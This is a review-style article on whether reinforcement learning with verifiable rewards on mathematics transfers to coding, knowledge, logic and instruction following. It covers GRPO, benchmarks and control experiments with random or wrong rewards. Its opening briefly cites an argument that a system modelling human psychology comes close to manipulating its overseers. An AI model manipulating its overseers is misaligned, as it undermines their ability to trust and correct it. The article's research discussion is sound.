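# Transfer from reinforcement learning on mathematics to general and agentic capabilities

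## Mathematical rewards, imitation and what counts as transfer

Since about 2024, developers have routinely trained language models by having them attempt mathematical problems and rewarding the attempts that end in the right answer. Transfer is the effect of this training on everything else the models do, from writing code and planning to playing strategy games.

Transfer from mathematics is of interest partly because mathematical answers are cheap to grade. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the problems are well posed and that a checker often has to compare only a single number or expression. If skill gained in mathematics carried over, a developer could improve a model's general ability by training it on problems that need no human grader.

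The other part concerns safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged researchers to work on advanced systems that do not model people. They argued that a system with an accurate picture of human psychology is close to one that can manipulate its overseers, and that a design that looks good to us is better evidence of a good design if the system never learned what looks good to us. Theorem proving was one of their examples of a hard task that makes no reference to people. Someone who shares this view may hope that a superb mathematics system would stay harmless elsewhere. But Kumar and Garrabrant also cautioned that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who set them, and that a system trained on human text is more likely to model humans than one trained in a generated virtual world. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human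 text before they receive any mathematical reward, so the hope has to rest on mathematical training leaving their other abilities roughly unchanged, rather than on ignorance of people. Experiments can test whether it does.

### From base model to reward

Developers start from a base model, a network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Any later training is called post-training. A base model may answer a mathematical question or continue with more questions in the same style, since either could plausibly come next in a text. Models tend to do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

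Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is post-training by imitation. The trainer gives the model a question and a finished solution, and the update raises the probability of each token in the solution given the tokens before it. When another model wrote the solutions, SFT is a form of distillation. Huan and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write full solutions to a set of mathematical problems, discarded those with wrong final answers, and trained a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, to reproduce the rest.

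In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a problem instead of being given solutions. A program checks each attempt, and the update makes successful ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, defines the reward as a constant if the answer is correct and zero if it is not, minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model in training and the model it started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here over the texts a model might write, so the penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. For arithmetic word problems, the check in *Tulu 3* extracts the final number from the model's answer and compares it with the known one, without evaluating the reasoning. The mathematical grader in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also checks only the final answer.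 It extracts the expression that the model has put in a box, rounds numbers where necessary and parses formulas with a computer-algebra library.

### One problem through a training step

The most common method for updating a model from a checker's scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. The older method, PPO, trains a second network, about the same size as the model, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO drops that network and compares several attempts at the same problem with one another.

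Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13. The correct answer is 9. The model writes eight attempts. Two give 9 as the final answer and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0.

1. The mean reward of the group is 2/8 = 0.25.
2. The population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.
3. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.
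4. Every token in an attempt receives the advantage of the whole attempt. The update pushes up the probability of the tokens in the two right attempts and pushes down the probability of the tokens in the six wrong ones.

GRPO limits each update in two ways. It gives no further credit for changing a token's probability once the ratio of new to old has moved past a narrow band around 1, and it subtracts a KL penalty of the kind just described. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 attempts per question and scored them with a reward model, a network trained to judge answers. The example instead uses an automatic check, which RLVR later made common.

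The method assigns credit crudely. An attempt that reaches 9 through two errors that cancel out gets the same 1.73 as a correct derivation, and when an attempt's only mistake is in its last line, training lowers the probability of all its correct lines too. Much of this presumably averages out over many thousands of problems.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the update for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G attempts at a problem are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(k(G − k))/G, and the update for that problem is exactly σ times a contrast between the right attempts and the wrong ones. The 0.433 in the example therefore also sets the size of the update. For groups of eight, σ peaks at 0.5, when four attempts are right, and is zero when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. A problem that the model solves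 one time in twenty produces eight failures in about two groups out of three, and those groups contribute nothing to the update. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of eight that contribute nothing at 44%.

At any given step, the reward can only strengthen what the model already manages some of the time. An experiment on problems far too hard or far too easy for its model would therefore find no transfer, because hardly any training took place. Two common variants adjust the advantages. Dr. GRPO skips the division by σ, which would make the advantages in the example 0.75 and −0.25, and DAPO discards groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong.

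Shao and colleagues write the SFT update in the same form as the GRPO update, as a sum over tokens in which a coefficient multiplies the direction that makes each token more likely. Under SFT the text is fixed and the coefficient is always 1. GRPO uses on-policy data, which is text the current model has just written, and its coefficient can be negative. SFT would therefore raise the probability of a given solution to the remainder problem whether a professor, a larger model or the same model a week earlier wrote it. It would also reinforce the author's habits, such as restating the question first, with the same weight as the modular arithmetic. GRPO shifts probability among outputs the model was already liable to produce. A simple comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning thus changes at least two things together, whose text the model trains on and whether failed attempts are penalized,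 and it is easy to attribute the effect of one to the other.

### The tests

Studies measure transfer using benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems scored in a fixed way. Six benchmarks recur across these studies.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for school students. Its organiser, MAA (the Mathematical Association of America), sets 15 questions in three hours, each with an integer from 0 to 999 as its answer.
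- MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition-level mathematics.
- LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, built from programming contests, runs a model's code against hidden tests and dates every problem, so that a tester can pick problems newer than the model.
- GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists score 65% and skilled outsiders with web access 34%, by the figures in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), and many studies use only its 198 hardest questions, GPQA Diamond.
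- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words.
- SWE-bench asks for repairs to real software. The version known as Verified has 500 issues from 12 Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

SWE-bench is the only agentic task of the six, in that the model takes a series of actions, such as opening files and running tests, and has to respond to the results. It is also the least reliable measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that training data includes test material, and recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are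 broken. Given these problems, small score differences on either benchmark deserve little weight.

### Transfer, preservation and forgetting

Researchers use "generalization" for quite different results, and the experiment by Huan and colleagues includes an example of each. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, once with GRPO and answer checking and once with SFT on the larger model's solutions. The GRPO model rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench. This is positive transfer, an improvement on a kind of task that the training did not include. The same model went from 69.2% to 70.0% on IFEval, which is preservation of an existing ability. The SFT model that copied long reasoning showed forgetting, falling from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval.

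The claim that reinforcement learning "generalizes better" than imitation could be true even if the model gained nothing outside mathematics and only lost less than a model trained by imitation. The difference matters to anyone hoping to build a contained mathematics system, because gains outside mathematics (positive transfer) are a problem for that goal, while keeping existing abilities (preservation) is not.

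Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the answers to each question before and after training. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right both times may have lost ten right answers and gained ten others. Some of these changes come from guessing. If the questions have four options, the paper's formula attributes about five of the ten losses to guesses that were right before training and wrong after. Harmon and colleagues also caution that gains often reflect better elicitation, meaning that the model already had the knowledge and training made it easier to get out.

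Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with a Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. They count anything above zero as positive transfer. The sign of the index is easier to trust than its size, because a low starting score inflates relative gains. On ACPBench, a set of questions about planning, the base model scored 10.7% and the reward-trained model 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. The relative gain on LiveCodeBench was 37%, so ACPBench supplies most of the non-mathematical reasoning average. Both SFT models also ended above 65% on ACPBench. Since such different training produced nearly the same jump from such a low start, part of the cause may be that the models learned to answer in the expected form.

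### What a claim about mathematical training needs

To show transfer from mathematics, a study first needs a training set that contains only mathematics, because gains from a mixed set could come from its other parts. In *Tulu 3* the RLVR stage raised the smaller model's IFEval score from 81.1% to 82.4%, but half of the 29,946 training prompts were themselves exercises in following checkable instructions. The same objection applies to DeepSeek-R1, because its early version, R1-Zero, was rewarded for working code as well as correct answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The objection also applies to OpenAI's o1, whose training mixture is not public.

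A claim of transfer also requires a comparison with the same model without the training, on a test that does not understate that model's ability. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a base model scored 13% on MATH-500, compared with 55% after supervised fine-tuning and 65% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The base model scored low largely because its answers did not follow the template the grader expected. Harmon and colleagues address this problem by giving base models a few worked examples in the prompt, solely to show the format.

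Even a comparison with a fair untrained baseline doesn't show whether the mathematics mattered or any reinforcement learning would have produced the same gain. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model as judge, nearly matched mathematical RLVR on mathematics and code. Determining whether a gain came from the mathematics requires a comparison run with a different reward or different problems.

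Last, the tests have to lie outside mathematics, because otherwise researchers cannot tell a model that is capable only in mathematics from a general model that was trained on mathematics. A test labelled "out-of-domain" may still be a mathematics test. Shao and colleagues apply the label to CMATH, a Chinese mathematics benchmark on which their model rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. The problems were unlike those in training, but the gain is not evidence of transfer to code or planning. The outside tests should also measure whether other abilities got worse. The *Tulu 3* team found that a higher score on the trained skill did not guarantee a higher average over all their evaluations, and some of the runs that did best on arithmetic word problems and IFEval did worse on other measures. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects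 that a score for correct answers can miss, including models declining to answer less often when they do not know and following instructions less faithfully. It treats reasoning gains from RLVR as provisional until researchers have controlled for such side effects.

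## Experiments that train on mathematics alone and test other reasoning

Mistral, a French AI developer, ran one of the simplest experiments of this kind while building its first reasoning model. *Magistral* (2025) describes how Mistral used reinforcement learning to train two copies of one 24-billion-parameter checkpoint (a saved state of a model), one only on mathematical problems and the other only on programming problems. Mistral then tested both copies on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench.

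Mistral's starting checkpoint scored 32.2% on AIME and 22.7% on LiveCodeBench. The copy trained on mathematics scored 62.5% and 38.3%, and the copy trained on code scored 49.7% and 42.7%. Training on mathematics thus raised the LiveCodeBench score by 15.6 points, more than three quarters of the 20-point gain from training on code. Better formatting is unlikely to explain the gain from mathematics, because the mathematics-only copy got no practice at formatting programs. Mistral's reward scheme requires a boxed expression in mathematical answers and a block of code only in programming answers.

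*Magistral* identifies the checkpoint only by its size, so it is unclear how much long reasoning about code it had already learned. The two tests are also similar because both consist mainly of contest-style problems that reward long, careful working. Mistral also found that instruction following and function calling (writing well-formed requests to outside software) hardly changed, but it measured those on Magistral Medium, whose training mixed mathematics with code. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) does isolate the effect of mathematics training on tool use, by training agents that have a code interpreter on mathematical problems only.

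### Coding after mathematical training

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained models on mathematics first and code second, originally to save time. Checking 1,024 mathematical answers took about four seconds, while running 1,024 programs against their tests took more than nine minutes. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its 14-billion-parameter version, two Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The mathematics stage used about 49,000 problems.

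On LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025, training on mathematics raised the smaller model's score from 37.6% to 44.4% and the larger model's from 53.1% to 58.6%. On problems from the following three months, the gains were about half as large, at 3.5 and 3.0 points. The later stage of training on code added another 2.5 to 7.4 points.

Some programming problems are counting exercises with answers written as programs, so a model could improve on them without getting better at programming. Chen and colleagues therefore sorted the LiveCodeBench problems by topic. After the models trained on mathematics, their accuracy rose on every topic, especially mathematical ones such as combinatorics. Accuracy on topics that depend more on implementation, such as string handling and simulation, rose substantially again after the models trained on code.

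Both of NVIDIA's starting models had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which is strong at programming, so the mathematical rewards may have improved coding skills the models gained from distillation. But prior distillation doesn't seem to be necessary. The base model that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics had not been distilled, and it gained 10.9 points on LiveCodeBench.

Some of the transfer may come from learning to use a long chain of thought well. Chen and colleagues at first limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, and the 7B model's AIME score dropped and then recovered over 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. When they doubled the limit, the average response grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 steps and the AIME score rose from 55% to 62%. A model that has learned to use longer reasoning on algebra could plausibly use it on programming too. The experiment does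 not separate the effect of learning to use longer reasoning from the effect of reasoning better at a given length.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model in the same distilled series, on 40,000 mathematical problems. They tested it on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in coding and five in what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 3.13 points in mathematics and fell by 1.81 points on the other benchmarks, and both changes were statistically significant.

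Eight of the twelve benchmarks outside mathematics improved, including six of the seven for coding. LiveCodeBench rose from 17.5% to 20.3%, and HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, rose from 65.2% to 68.9%. The average change is still negative, at −1.81, because Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of questions. Only two benchmarks fell by more than 1.81 points. MedQA, a set of medical questions, fell from 26.1% to 23.3%, and FinBench, a set of financial questions, fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. The experiment is evidence of harm in those two subjects and of modest positive transfer to coding.

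The training run was also short, at 625 steps with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Chen and colleagues' larger model needed longer than that just to recover from a similar limit. The gain in mathematics was only three points, so there was little improvement to transfer. But more training might not have helped. When Hu and colleagues extended the run to two passes through the data, the gap between mathematics and the other subjects widened during the first pass and then levelled off.

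In a repeat of the experiment on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics scores improved by 6.47 points and scores in the other subjects by 1.41, again a statistically significant change. Hu and colleagues treat the two runs as consistent because mathematics gained about five points more than the other subjects in both. But the other subjects' scores fell in the first run and rose in this one, so the runs disagree on whether mathematical training makes a model more capable elsewhere. The pattern across subjects also reversed. Llama's MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its score on MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, fell from 56.1% to 39.5%.

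The training recipe seems to matter as much as the starting model. Hu and colleagues also compared 18 public models with the models each was trained from. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the developers used different data, algorithms and settings. Three of the 18, however, started from the same 1.5B distilled model and were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Outside mathematics, DeepScaleR gained 1.67 points, STILL-3 lost 1.33 and Open-RS3 lost 0.34.

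### When two coding tests disagree

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, also found a steep fall on MBPP. They separately trained the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 problems from the DeepScaleR collection. The Instruct version had already learned to follow instructions from examples. The base model rose from 56.4% to 76.0% on MATH-500 and from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval, but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP. HumanEval and MBPP both test writing short Python programs, so these opposite results suggest interpreting the MBPP fall with caution.

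Li and colleagues average the two coding scores, get a decline from 67.5% to 60.6%, and conclude that mathematical training hinders coding because mathematics and coding need different kinds of reasoning. The separate scores don't fit that explanation as well. Both benchmarks ask for short Python functions, and a model that had become worse at writing them should not have gained 12 points on one of the benchmarks. Li and colleagues did, however, put three worked examples in the MBPP prompt and none in the HumanEval prompt.

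In another experiment, they trained the base model on logic puzzles and then tested it with three different templates, the fixed text that surrounds a question. The same weights scored 3.0% on MBPP with one template, 51.8% with the template used in training and 64.4% with a third. A change in answering habits could therefore easily account for the 25-point fall on MBPP after mathematical training, although Li and colleagues did not run the same check on the mathematics-trained model.

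The Instruct model lost 4.9 points on HumanEval and 9.2 on MBPP. This is better evidence of some real damage to coding than the base model's larger drop, because both scores fell and the Instruct model had less to learn about answering in the expected form.

Narrow mathematical training did worse. When Li and colleagues also trained the base model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, its HumanEval score fell from 70.1% to 23.8%. When they trained it on Countdown and the DeepScaleR problems together, it ended at 66.5%. A single kind of puzzle does not represent the variety of mathematics well. Skill did not reliably carry over within mathematics either. The base model that gained almost 20 points on MATH-500 fell from 1.05% to 0.04% on Countdown, mostly because it broke the rule that every number must be used exactly once.

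The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model for 200 steps on a broad range of mathematical problems, and separately on a selection of mostly harder ones. Training on the harder set led to a higher score on AIME 2024 (21.7% against 15.8%) but a lower one on HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%), where accuracy fell sharply after about 100 steps. LiveCodeBench scores barely differed, at 10.7% and 11.1%. Choosing training problems purely to improve contest mathematics may therefore reduce transfer to easy tasks in other domains.

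### Knowledge and instruction following

The largest reported gains outside mathematics come from Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They trained ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, each on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on its formatting. They then tested the models on IFEval, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in dozens of subjects.

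All ten models improved on MMLU and on IFEval, where they gained 2.9 to 9.0 points. Nine improved on GPQA. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 22.7% to 20.2%, a difference of five questions. Mistral-Small-24B improved the most, from 31.7% to 78.8% on MMLU and from 20.2% to 45.0% on GPQA.

Zeng and colleagues interpret this as strong generalization. But 8,000 mathematical problems cannot have taught a model law or anatomy, so Mistral-Small-24B must have had most of that knowledge already. Before training, it scored below the 25% that random guessing among four options would get on GPQA, which suggests that its score understated what it knew. Zeng and colleagues also report that base models often kept generating irrelevant text early in training, which would leave a grader with no answer to mark.

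Both models improved less on MMLU's science and mathematics questions than on MMLU as a whole. Mistral-Small-24B gained 43.0 points on those questions and 47.1 overall, and Qwen-2.5-32B gained 18.3 and 19.8. If better quantitative reasoning had driven the improvement, scores on the science and mathematics questions should have risen the most. Most of the MMLU gain probably came from learning to answer in a form that a grader can read. This effect is useful, but almost any training that rewards finished answers might have produced it.

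GPQA is more interesting because its questions often need several steps of working. Qwen-2.5-14B doubled its GPQA score from 24.8% to 50.0%. Since it also started at the level of guessing, the 25-point gain mixes better reasoning with better presentation, and Zeng and colleagues have no condition that would separate the two. The same uncertainty applies to Llama's jump on MedQA in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Mathematical training did little for knowledge-heavy questions when the starting model could already answer properly, as the 1.5B distilled model could. Its score rose by two points on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, stayed the same on LegalBench, and fell on finance and medicine.

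### Logic puzzles, tables and tracing programs

Cheng and colleagues covered more kinds of reasoning than the other teams. They assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 automatically checkable problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation problems, the model works out a piece of code's output or input without running it. To test transfer, they trained the Qwen2.5-7B and 32B base models separately on 3,000 problems from each domain, then tested every trained model on all six domains.

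Mathematics, code and science benefited from training on other domains. Logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the training included them. The results for the two model sizes looked very similar. Within the domains that benefited, scores on easier tests such as MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP rose readily with outside training, while scores on the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench rose much less. Mistral's gain of 15.6 points on LiveCodeBench does not fit well with this last finding. The reason may be that Mistral trained for longer and on more problems, since the collection it built had 38,000 mathematical problems after filtering.

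Two choices in the analysis affect how strongly the results support this pattern. Cheng and colleagues rescaled each test separately in their heat map, so a strong colour marks the best result on that test, which may be only a small gain. For each run, they also chose the checkpoint with the best average across all the tests. This favours checkpoints that do well outside the training domain, and a developer who cared only about mathematics would have chosen a different one.

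Cheng and colleagues also compared finished models. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a public model whose developers concentrated on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, while Guru-32B, which Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains, scored 34.9%. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what they own, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.54% and Guru scored 45.2%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the model that was better at mathematics could do almost no deductive logic.

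The score probably shouldn't be taken literally. The grader awards partial credit in proportion to how much of the answer is right, so even guesses in the correct form should earn more than half a percent. A score so close to zero suggests that the grader could not parse most of the answers. Li and colleagues' template experiment supports this, since their puzzle-trained model scored 0.56% on Zebra puzzles with one template and 30.7% with another.

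Li and colleagues' results on logic are mixed. After training on the DeepScaleR problems, their base model rose from 0.27% to 21.5% on Zebra puzzles, but it reached 31.2% after training on code alone, so most of the gain again seems to come from learning to present an answer. The Instruct model fell from 31.5% to 29.7% after mathematical training. Knights-and-knaves puzzles are a better test. The solver must work out from the characters' statements which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Mathematical training raised the Instruct model's score on these puzzles from 10.1% to 25.0%, a sizeable gain but far short of the 99.1% it reached after training on the puzzles directly.

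The table lists the experimental designs. A model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions can reason at length about code before the mathematical training begins, so its later gains support a narrower claim about transfer than a base model's gains would.

| Experiment | Starting model | Earlier distillation on code | Mathematical problems | Results outside mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
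| *Magistral* | 24B checkpoint | Not stated | Mistral's own set | LiveCodeBench 22.7 → 38.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes, from DeepSeek-R1 | 49,000 | LiveCodeBench 37.6 → 44.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes, from DeepSeek-R1 | 49,000 | LiveCodeBench 53.1 → 58.6 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Mistral-Small-24B base | None from DeepSeek-R1 | 8,000 | MMLU 31.7 → 78.8; GPQA 20.2 → 45.0; IFEval 17.4 → 23.5 |
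| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B base | None from DeepSeek-R1 | 8,000 | MMLU 38.6 → 47.0; GPQA 23.7 → 29.8; IFEval 21.3 → 25.9 |
| Hu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes, from DeepSeek-R1 | 40,000 | LiveCodeBench 17.5 → 20.3; FinBench 52.0 → 44.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None from DeepSeek-R1 | 40,000 | LiveCodeBench 8.0 → 8.5; MBPP 56.1 → 39.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | None from DeepSeek-R1 | 10,000 | HumanEval 70.1 → 82.0; MBPP 64.8 → 39.2 |
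| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None from DeepSeek-R1 | 10,000 | HumanEval 82.9 → 78.1; knights and knaves 10.1 → 25.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B base | None from DeepSeek-R1 | 3,000 | Gains in code and science; little in logic, simulation or tables |

### Does familiarity explain who gains?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the domains that gained are the ones most common in the base model's pretraining data. That data includes a lot of mathematics, code and science, so on this view the model already has the relevant skills, and reinforcement learning on almost any reasoning task brings them out. The data includes few logic grids or financial tables, so the model has less existing skill at those tasks and has to learn them by training on them directly.

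Cheng and colleagues support their explanation with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If training merely brings out existing skill, the base model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. On AIME, the 7B base model caught up with Guru-7B at 64 attempts. On Zebra puzzles, both Guru models solved problems that their base models did not solve. But the 32B base model never caught up on AIME, even though mathematics is as familiar a subject as any. Cheng and colleagues also found that the number of attempts a base model needs to catch up varies with the randomness of the sampling, and they advise caution in reading that number as the limit of what a model can do.

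The hypothesis is plausible, but none of these experiments measured familiarity. Cheng and colleagues infer it from what Qwen's pretraining data probably contained. The simulation tasks don't fit the hypothesis easily, because they consist of ordinary Python, which is abundant in pretraining data. On CRUXEval-I, a simulation benchmark in which the model infers a program's input from its output, the mathematics-focused Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B scored 69.4%, compared with 61.7% for Guru-7B, whose training included simulation.

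Hu and colleagues instead explain transfer by the similarity between domains. They had a language model label the steps in worked solutions with categories such as planning, executing and verifying, then compared the mix of steps between domains using Jeffreys divergence, a symmetric form of KL divergence. Mathematics and code were the closest pair, at 0.18, compared with 0.29 for mathematics and the knowledge-intensive subjects and 0.69 for code and those subjects. The similarity explanation fits the gains in coding and the losses in finance. It fits the results on logic puzzles less well, because these require highly structured reasoning but still improved little in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

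Low starting scores alone could produce the same pattern. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the tests with the smallest gains, such as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, were also the ones on which the base model scored lowest. A modest improvement in general reasoning might raise a model's score from 60% to 70% on a moderately difficult test but leave it near zero on a very hard one. Familiarity, similarity and difficulty are correlated in these experiments. To separate them, a researcher could pretrain two models on data that differ only in the number of logic puzzles, give both the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, and compare them on new puzzles.

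Unlike similarity, familiarity also predicts transfer into mathematics from largely unrelated subjects.

### From puzzles and software to mathematics

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B Qwen2.5 Instruct model on fewer than 5,000 program-generated knights-and-knaves puzzles, with no mathematics in the training set. Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%, and the model solved 67% of puzzles with eight characters after training on puzzles with three to seven. Its AIME score rose by 125% and its score on the AMC, an easier contest, by 38%. Both are relative gains, so the AIME figure in particular may be large because the starting score was low.

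Li and colleagues also tested transfer from puzzles to mathematics, and they reported absolute scores. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised their base model's MATH-500 score from 56.4% to 68.4%, about three fifths of the gain from training on mathematics. The Instruct model, which had less to learn about presenting answers, rose from 69.0% to 73.2%, slightly above the 72.6% it reached after training on the DeepScaleR problems. Their AIME results are too noisy to add much. They report 20% for the puzzle-trained base model in one comparison and 10% in another, a difference of three questions out of thirty.

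Reinforcement learning on software tasks gives a similar result. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes training a Llama 3 model this way using only records of real software changes. The model proposes a fix, and the reward measures how closely it resembles the one developers made. The trained model showed what the paper calls "generalized reasoning skills" beyond software repair. In Mistral's experiment, the copy trained only on programming gained 17.5 points on AIME, more than half of the 30.3 points gained from training on mathematics. Li and colleagues saw a smaller effect, and its direction depended on the starting model. Training on code raised the Instruct model's MATH-500 score from 69.0% to 72.0% but lowered the base model's from 56.4% to 50.8%. They attribute the base model's drop to answers in a format from which their grader could not extract a result.

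Hu and colleagues trained a third copy of their 1.5B model on 40,000 knowledge questions, having filtered out mathematics, code and simple fact recall. Its AIME score still rose from 27.9% to 32.3%, compared with 31.9% for the copy trained on mathematics. The mathematics copy did better on the other school-level tests, scoring 78.9% on GSM8K against 75.7%.

Mathematics therefore does not seem to be a uniquely good source of general reasoning, even if its answers are unusually easy to check. The results also weaken the case that mathematical training transfers because it teaches something specifically mathematical, since any of these subjects could teach a habit of working carefully towards a checkable answer. Part of the gain in mathematics may be specific to Qwen models, whose scores, as Cheng and colleagues point out, can rise even with random or wrong rewards. Neither Mistral's result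 nor *SWE-RL* depends on Qwen.

Training on several domains together has had mixed results. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on all six domains matched or beat the single-domain models on their own subjects, though it also saw six times as many problems. Li and colleagues found that adding puzzles to mathematics raised their base model's mathematical average from 47.5% to 49.7% but cut its coding average from 64.2% to 44.9%. Adding code as well restored most of the lost coding performance. *When Domains Interact* (2026) studies this question in mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, and describes the effects between domains as asymmetric and sensitive to the order of training.

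These teams trained no model larger than 32 billion parameters on mathematics alone. *Ring-Zero* (2026) has since applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion parameters, which has much more knowledge and skill for the training to bring out. Hu and colleagues' survey found no sign that larger models transfer better, but it compared only a few pairs of models, and in one pair the larger model came from a different family.

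## Control experiments on what the mathematical reward teaches

Several gains in the previous section looked more like models learning to present an answer than learning to reason. The same doubt applies to gains in mathematics, because a reward for correct answers might teach new skills or only bring out skills that the base model already had but seldom used. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by weakening the training until the model could learn almost nothing from it, and by giving the base model many more attempts.

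### Rewards that ignore the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept GRPO and the training problems fixed and changed only the rule for earning a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| An attempt earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
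| its answer matches the most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a label chosen because it is wrong | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a boxed expression, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The coin flip carries no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct answers.

Part of the explanation is a habit particular to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and then predicted the output, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of its answers in ordinary language. Under every reward in the table, the share of answers with code rose to around 90% or more. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from language to code.

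Some of this effect appears without training. When Shao and colleagues forced each answer to begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, presumably because that model lacked such a skill.

Random rewards can favour a good habit over a bad one because they tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. This bias comes from clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update moves a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards would push each token up as often as down, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Once a token's probability has left the allowed band, clipping removes pushes that would take it further away and keeps those that bring it back. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example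 with a band of 20% on either side. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, above any possible probability, so it can leave the band only by falling, and the remaining push is always upward. A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can leave on either side, so the remaining push can go in either direction.

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the clipping in three ways. The reliable gain disappeared, and performance in separate runs rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are and uses no information from the reward.

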